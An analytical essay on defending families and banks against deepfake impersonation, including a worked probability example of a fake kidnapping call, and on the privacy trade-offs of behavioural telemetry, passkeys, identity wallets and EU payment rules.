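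*Not All Challenges Are Equal* (Firc, Drtil and colleagues, 2026) tested video checks in 108 live sessions with six volunteers. The volunteers appeared as themselves in 36 sessions and used one of two real-time face-swapping tools to wear someone else's face in the other 72. Each session began with two seconds of holding still, followed by five to nine random actions such as turning the head, smiling or covering an eye. Detection software scored 0.878 on the still segment and 0.988 on the actions, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The complete system wrongly accepted two of the 72 fakes and rejected four of the 36 genuine sessions, so one genuine caller in nine would have needed another way to prove their identity.

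Covering part of the face with a hand did not help against one of the tools. The detector's score fell to 0.840, from 0.910 with the face still. This is probably because that tool has a setting that leaves objects in front of the face unaltered, though the researchers didn't test it with the setting off. The fakes also took longer to complete each action, typically 3.6 to 4.0 seconds against 3.1 for real people. A person watching the call could hardly use such a small difference, especially on a bad connection.

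These figures come from six people of one broad ethnic group, and software did the judging. A mother on a video call does not have that software, and the experiments did not measure what she would notice by eye. *DeepFake Detection in Dyadic Video Calls using Point of Gaze Tracking* (Kohler, Vijaykumar and Imtiaz, 2025) proposes a check that needs no gestures and works out where on the screen the caller is looking. This check would also have to run as software during the call.

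Any particular challenge probably keeps its advantage for a year or two. An earlier team proposed nine audio tasks after testing them against a voice converter published in 2021, but six no longer worked well when Mittal and colleagues tried a converter from 2023. Their own ten tasks may have become less effective in the two years since, and they never tested them against commercial cloning services. The software has also become faster. According to *Expose Your Disguise* (2026), live voice conversion can now run with a delay of less than a tenth of a second, and *From Short Clips to Real-Time Streams* (2026) presents a face-swapping method designed for live streams.

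Mittal and colleagues argue that some challenge will always defeat the software, because it doesn't model the physics of a human throat. They may be right, but a family can't tell which challenges currently work, while a bank can retest its list and replace the ones that fail. A family may still find a challenge worth trying on a long video call, but it is little use in a ransom call, where the supposed daughter sobs a few words before a man takes the phone away.

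### A ransom call from first ring to resolution

The people and probabilities in this example are invented. At 2:10 on a Tuesday afternoon, Helen answers a call from an unknown number. A woman who sounds like her daughter Maya sobs, "Mum, I'm so sorry", and a man demands $5,000 and tells Helen not to hang up. As in the earlier calculations, the example assumes that 95% of such calls are hoaxes.

Helen writes "says he has Maya" on an envelope and shows it to her husband, David, who goes into the next room with his own phone. She asks the caller to let Maya say the family's code word. He shouts that she is in no position to ask. A hoaxer would almost always refuse, but so would perhaps 80% of real kidnappers, so the refusal barely changes the odds. If Helen had heard the right word, the chance of a hoax would have fallen sharply, to 9%, assuming that one in 1,000 hoaxers and 20% of real kidnappers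 could produce it.

David calls Maya, and nobody answers. She misses about 40% of calls on working afternoons, so this is only a little worrying. He sends a location request, which also goes unanswered. He learns almost nothing more from this, because whatever kept her from answering the phone would also keep her from seeing the request.

| Time | What the family learns | How likely in a hoax | How likely in a real abduction | Chance of a hoax |
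|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2:10 | A man demands money | | | 95% |
| 2:12 | He won't let her give the code word | 100% | 80% | 96% |
| 2:13 | Maya doesn't answer her phone | 40% | 95% | 91% |
| 2:14 | She doesn't approve the location request | 100% | 100% | 91% |
| 2:19 | A receptionist sees her in a meeting | 70% | 0.5% | 99.9% |

At 2:14 there is about a 1 in 11 chance that the abduction is real, which is more than enough reason to call the police. David first rings Maya's office at the reception number on the family's list. The receptionist offers to look for her and ring back, and David calls the police while he waits. Helen keeps the man talking by asking him to repeat the payment instructions, and pays nothing.

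The receptionist rings back at 2:19 and says that Maya is in a meeting room with six colleagues and her phone is in her coat. The 0.5% figure allows for the chance that the receptionist mistook someone else for her. This evidence is largely independent of the earlier silence because the receptionist saw Maya in person.

Maya fetches the phone and calls David through the messaging app where they once compared keys. The app shows that the call is from her phone, he recognises her, and she doesn't use the duress word. Together with the receptionist's presence beside her, this gives him good evidence that it is her, that she has her phone, and that she is unhurt and free. Helen hangs up at 2:21. David tells the police that Maya is safe, and they save the caller's number and report the call.

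The receptionist might instead have said that Maya never came back from lunch. If that happens in 5% of hoaxes and 80% of real abductions, the chance of a hoax drops from 91% to 38%. David should then tell the police at once, and Helen should record whatever the man sends. With the police advising her, she can ask him for something only Maya could answer, such as what burned in the oven on Sunday. A correct answer would make an abduction almost certain, but it would also be evidence that Maya was alive to give it.

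## Should public identity systems rely on continuous behavioural data?

Banks, governments and online platforms serve too many people to verify each one by phone, so they need checks that software can run. One option is behavioural telemetry, in which a system continuously collects or scores data on how a person moves, types, travels and uses devices. It can make a useful alarm if a false alarm delays the customer by only a few seconds. But it is a poor way to prove who somebody is, and other designs do that better with much less data.

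### The rival designs

Banks usually score behaviour on a server, either their own or one run by a supplier such as BioCatch. The server's operator holds the measurements, so it can find new uses for them later.

The phone could instead make the comparison and release only the result:

1. The bank sends a random number that it has never used before.
2. The phone compares recent touches and movements with its model of the owner, which never leaves the phone.
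3. A secret key in the phone's security chip signs "yes" or "no" together with the random number.
4. The bank checks the signature. An old answer would contain a different number, so nobody can replay one.

The bank learns one answer and when it arrived, but it still has to trust the phone's software, which device attestation can only partly confirm.

A passkey is a login key that replaces a password. It uses the same kind of key pair as an encrypted messaging app, with a separate pair for each website. To log in, the owner unlocks the phone with a finger, face or PIN, and the phone signs a random number from the site. It signs only for the genuine web address, so a fake bank site gets nothing it can use. The NIST guidelines by Temoshok and colleagues require government services at the middle of three security levels to offer a login with this protection against fake sites. At the top level,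 the key must also be impossible to copy off the device. Most passkeys don't meet this requirement because they sync between the owner's devices, which helps if a phone is lost.

A digital identity wallet is a phone app that holds official documents, such as a driving licence. It can reveal one fact without the rest, which is called selective disclosure. When a government issues the licence, it attaches a different long random number to each fact, scrambles each pair into a code that nobody can reverse, and signs the list of codes. To prove she is over 18, a woman sends a shop the signed list, the fact "over 18" and its random number. The shop scrambles that pair the same way and finds the result on the list. It can't work out her name or address, because it doesn't have the random numbers for those facts.

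But the signed list is unique to her, so two shops that compared records could tell that the same person had visited both. A wallet can avoid this by using a fresh copy for each visit, or by proving mathematically that it holds a valid signature without showing it.

A personhood credential shows that someone is a real person without giving their name. An issuer checks that the applicant is real and doesn't already have a credential. She can then prove to a website that she holds one without revealing which. The site receives a code that stays the same whenever she returns, so she can't open a thousand accounts, and each site gets a different code. This could help a platform limit fake accounts. It wouldn't help a mother who gets a ransom call, because the scammer is also a real person and could hold a credential.

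Signed provenance records, which document how a photo or video was made, could restore some of the value of the old proof-of-life photo. Under the main industry standard, C2PA, a camera signs each picture along with the time, and editing software adds a signed note of each change. A trustworthy time would show that the picture is recent, as the day's newspaper used to. But a kidnapper could use his own camera to photograph a generated image on a good screen, and the result would carry a genuine signature. Most pictures carry no such record, and many apps strip it out, so a missing record proves nothing.

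| Design | What a good result shows | What the operator learns |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural scoring on a server | Probably the usual person, with frequent errors | Detailed records of typing, movement and often location |
| Behavioural scoring on the phone | The same, if the phone's software is genuine | A yes or no, and the time |
| Passkey | Somebody could unlock a device that holds the key | Which account logged in, and when |
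| Identity wallet | An authority issued this document to this wallet | The facts shown, and possibly where else she showed them |
| Personhood credential | A real person obtained it, though someone else may be using it | A code that differs from site to site |
| Signed media record | Which device made the file, when, and how software changed it | Time and device, sometimes place, for anyone who has the file |

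None of these designs shows that a person is free. Temoshok and colleagues acknowledge that account holders sometimes cooperate with attackers and that login technology can do virtually nothing about it. A captive who unlocks her phone for a kidnapper looks the same to the bank as a customer who is helping a fraudster.

### What NIST permits

NIST's guidelines let government agencies monitor for fraud after login, and companies may adopt the same rules. Most of the signals they use, such as typing rhythm and location, affect privacy, so agencies must include them in a privacy risk assessment, which estimates how likely a problem is and how much harm it would do.

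Temoshok and colleagues treat consent as a way of sharing a risk with users, which is appropriate only if users could reasonably be expected to assess and accept that risk. This test is hard to meet for behavioural data, because few people know that a phone's motion record can show whether they pray. An agency also can't require users to agree to additional uses of their data in order to log in.

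An open session is not evidence that the user is present. An app can keep its access to an account long after the user has left, and the guidelines forbid services from treating that access alone as a sign of presence. Likewise, a father who sees that his daughter's account is "online" should not take that alone as a sign that she is there.

### When typing counts as proof in Europe

Under European payment law, a login that uses strong customer authentication requires at least two of three things: something the customer knows, such as a password; something she has, such as a phone; and something she is, which regulators call inherence. The European Banking Authority, which interprets the rules, accepts that inherence can include typing rhythm, the angle at which someone holds a phone, and a heart rate that uniquely identifies the person. Each method must have a very low chance of letting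 in somebody else.

Derek Dempsey, a consultant, asked the European Banking Authority whether a login decision could rest half on typing recognition and half on data such as device and location. He thought typing recognition was very unproven, and noted that most suppliers combined it with other data, which suggested to him that few trusted it alone. The authority answered in *On the requirements for 'inherence' in strong customer authentication (SCA)* that the behavioural element must meet the standard by itself. Banks may use location and browser data as additional security, but these don't count as part of the login.

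This rule is sensible, because without it a familiar phone on a familiar network could make up for a weak typing match, as when a partner uses the phone at home. It is also hard to satisfy. The authority's answer gives no figure for "very low", but the equal error rates of 10% or more in realistic typing tests are clearly too high.

In another question to the European Banking Authority, *Use of behavioural data for SCA*, the questioner objected that banks might have to capture keystrokes and navigation from customers' own devices, even though some device makers deliberately block this to protect privacy. The questioner proposed scoring the device, phone number and account activity instead. The authority confirmed only that scores derived from the body's own behaviour can count as inherence, subject to data protection law. The rule therefore gives a bank that wants passive data to count towards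 a login a reason to record its customers' physical behaviour more closely. The bank can avoid this by using a key on the phone and a fingerprint, which need neither kind of score.

### The payment law on its way

The EU is close to replacing these rules with a Payment Services Regulation. *Two EU sites, two clocks* (Berryman, 2026) reports from the Council's voting results that the member states adopted their position on 29 October by 27 votes to 0. A European Parliament committee approved the text on 1 December, and the full Parliament is due to vote on 14 December, according to *Victims of Fake Bank Calls Would Get Their Money Back* (The Portugal Brief, 2026). Most of the rules would apply 21 months after the law enters into force, so probably from late 2028.

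The compromise text that the Council of the EU circulated in April 2026 makes monitoring compulsory. The payer's bank must check every payment before making it, and the recipient's bank must check before releasing the money. If the payer's bank can't show that both banks checked, it has to refund the payer, unless the payer acted fraudulently. The payer's bank may use payment history, network addresses, device identifiers and the "environmental and behavioural characteristics" typical of how the customer uses her login.

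Several limits protect the customer. Banks that suspect fraud must exchange information with one another, but they may not pass on those behavioural characteristics. An unusual payment is not enough by itself to justify suspicion. A bank may keep monitoring data only as long as it needs them, and for at most five years after the customer leaves. Because the five years start only when she leaves, a customer who joined at 25 and left at 65 could in theory have records there until she was 70. A bank that has to pay for missed checks also has an incentive to argue that it needs the data.

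The same text would let a bank accept two inherence elements alone, such as a face and a typing rhythm, if the bank convinces its regulator that the two are independent and the login is highly secure. Independence means that breaking one element does not weaken the other. But a sister of similar build may match the owner on both touch and gait, so two behaviours could pass the legal test and still fail together without anyone breaking either.

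The new refund rule would do little for the victim of a fake kidnapping. The Portugal Brief explains that it covers a consumer deceived by a fraudster posing as her own bank, but not one who paid a stranger posing as a relative. Behavioural scoring would also be a weak defence, since the frightened mother making the payment is the genuine customer. The law's rule on raising payment limits might help her more. An increase requested by app or phone takes effect only after a delay, which is four hours by default. That would have covered most of the five and a half hours Deborah Del Mastro spent on the phone, and it needs no record of how anyone types.

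### Where the European wallet stands

EU law requires every member state to offer its residents an identity wallet by 24 December 2026. Only three had done so by mid-September, according to Euronews' *EU digital wallet* (2026). Gatis Ozols, a Latvian official, says practically no country will meet the deadline, and Daily Baltic's *EU digital identity wallet likely to launch in first half of 2027* (2026) reports that the European Commission is still working on the certification requirements. Both accounts can be right if these three wallets have not yet passed certification.

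The wallet will be optional, and EU law protects people who don't use one from losing access to services. The law also requires a design that prevents issuers from tracking where people show their documents. Digital rights groups doubt that the safeguards are ready. Euronews' *One wallet, 27 systems* (2026) reports their warning that a system meant to protect privacy could make Europeans easier to track. For example, reusing one signed list could make people easier to track even if nobody collects data on their typing or movement.

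A wallet would probably help a family most when a stranger calls and claims to be a police officer or a lawyer. Relatives can agree on a code word with one another, but not with a stranger. An official could instead show a signed credential, if governments issue them for that purpose.

### The case for continuous data

The best argument for behavioural data is that a login, however strong, happens once, and malware such as Herodotus can take control of the phone afterwards. A passkey can't help at that point unless the bank asks for it again before each payment. Monitoring can detect that the person or program now using the account behaves differently from the owner.

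Suppliers also say the method is convenient. ID Tech Wire reports that TypingDNA, which sells typing recognition, argues that nearly everyone has a keyboard and that customers need no special scanner. This vendor's argument concerns ease of use, not accuracy.

There seems to be no independent measurement of how much fraud behavioural scoring prevents. Banks and their suppliers hold the data, and they rarely publish how many customers a system wrongly stopped. The evidence for strong logins is better. In figures that European regulators published in 2024, card fraud was about ten times as common when the other party was outside the European Economic Area, where the two-element rule may not apply. Other differences between countries probably explain some of the gap. The new payment law requires banks to report fraud and refunds every year, but those totals won't show how much fraud each defence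 prevented. A bank could measure the effect of typing data by leaving it out of the score for a random group of customers and comparing their losses with those of other customers.

Rough arithmetic shows why a bank might want an inaccurate alarm. Suppose that criminals take over one session in 10,000, and that monitoring catches 80% of those and wrongly flags 0.5% of honest sessions. In 10 million sessions, it would catch 800 of 1,000 takeovers and flag 49,995 honest customers, so only about one alarm in 63 would be real. If each honest customer flagged spends ten seconds on a fingerprint check, the false alarms take up about 139 hours in total, which is a reasonable burden for stopping 800 thefts. If the bank instead freezes each flagged account for a day, about 50,000 honest customers lose access to their money, and the alarm becomes hard to justify.

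### The case against it

The first privacy objection is that behaviour is hard to change. A customer can replace a stolen password within minutes, but she can't easily change how she walks if a thief copies the records of her gait. Podapati and colleagues also found that the systems in their review handled user consent and legal compliance inconsistently, and that only about 29% of the studies dealt with compliance at all. The review gives conflicting figures, 38% and 48%, for the share of papers that reported wrongful refusals as a problem. These refusals were worst in systems with fixed thresholds, which couldn't adjust when an injury changed how someone held the phone.

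A public system must decide who the customer is, and in cases of domestic abuse it may mistake the abuser for the survivor. If the abuser set up the survivor's bank account or uses it every day, the bank's profile describes the abuser, and the bank may flag the survivor's login as suspicious.

Ordinary security notices can make matters worse for a woman preparing to leave her partner. Temoshok and colleagues require a government service to notify every email address and phone number on file when someone adds a new login key or recovers an account. This protects well against a stranger, because the real owner learns of the intrusion. But when the woman secures her account before leaving, the notice also goes to any address her partner can read. She would have to remove those addresses first, and if the service also notifies an address when it is removed, that notice would alert him.

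### Does scoring on the phone solve the problem?

On-device scoring removes the largest privacy risk, the company's record of the customer's behaviour. Partial versions already look feasible. Lantzos and colleagues cite a study that used only Wi-Fi signals to distinguish a device's registered surroundings from 11 other locations, without storing personal information. Their own system passes a score to the software that decides whether to grant access. A score reveals more than a yes or no because it can show the customer's routine changing gradually before any threshold is crossed.

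Yes-or-no answers reveal more about a person the more often someone asks for them. If a family app checks every five minutes whether a woman is using her phone, it collects 288 answers a day. A long run of "no" overnight shows when she sleeps, and a "yes" at 3 a.m. shows that she was awake. Each answer also arrives over a network connection, which may reveal roughly where she is, and even a missing answer gives the family some information.

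Someone who can choose the questions can learn far more from the answers. Suppose a phone answers only yes or no about its location, in a city 16 kilometres on each side. A jealous partner asks whether the phone's owner is in the western half, then whether she is in the northern half of that, and so on. Each answer halves the area, so 14 questions narrow it from 256 square kilometres to a square 125 metres wide, provided she stays still.

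Adding random errors to the phone's answers does little by itself to prevent surveillance. If the phone gave the wrong answer a quarter of the time, a family that asked once would be misled that often, but a partner who asked the same question 21 times and believed the majority would be right 99.4% of the time. The errors would therefore mislead people who ask rarely far more than someone who asks constantly.

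Limiting what a phone reveals, and how often, works better than adding noise to its answers. The phone could answer one fixed question, repeat the same answer for an hour, accept only a few requests a day and show the owner who had asked. Three answers a day come to 1,095 a year, compared with 105,120 at one every five minutes. These limits hold against a bank or an employer, which doesn't have the phone, but a partner who knows the PIN could loosen them in the settings.

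The signature would also help to expose a woman who leaves her phone elsewhere to keep a visit private from her partner. The more reliable the answer, the more reason an employer, an insurer or a controlling partner has to demand it. Selective disclosure limits what a phone reveals by default, but it can't protect someone who isn't free to refuse. The rules on wallets suggest a legal remedy for public services, where the law can forbid penalties for people who opt out, but no comparable rule covers what a husband asks for at home.

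On-device scoring also needs a phone with a security chip, recent software and one regular user. That excludes people who share a phone, keep an old one or don't own one. Under the EU's payment text, a bank can't make login depend on a smartphone unless the customer has chosen an app-only service. It must also give older people, disabled people and people with few digital skills a free login method that suits them, though it doesn't have to give them a device.

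The alternative has to be nearly as strong as the main route, which is difficult to achieve. Temoshok and colleagues describe replacing a lost login key as the weak point of many systems, because the service has few ways left to recognise the customer and often settles for a cheaper, less secure check. If a bank lets customers without a suitable phone identify themselves to a call centre by answering a few personal questions, a criminal can call the same number, claim to have lost the phone and answer in a cloned voice.
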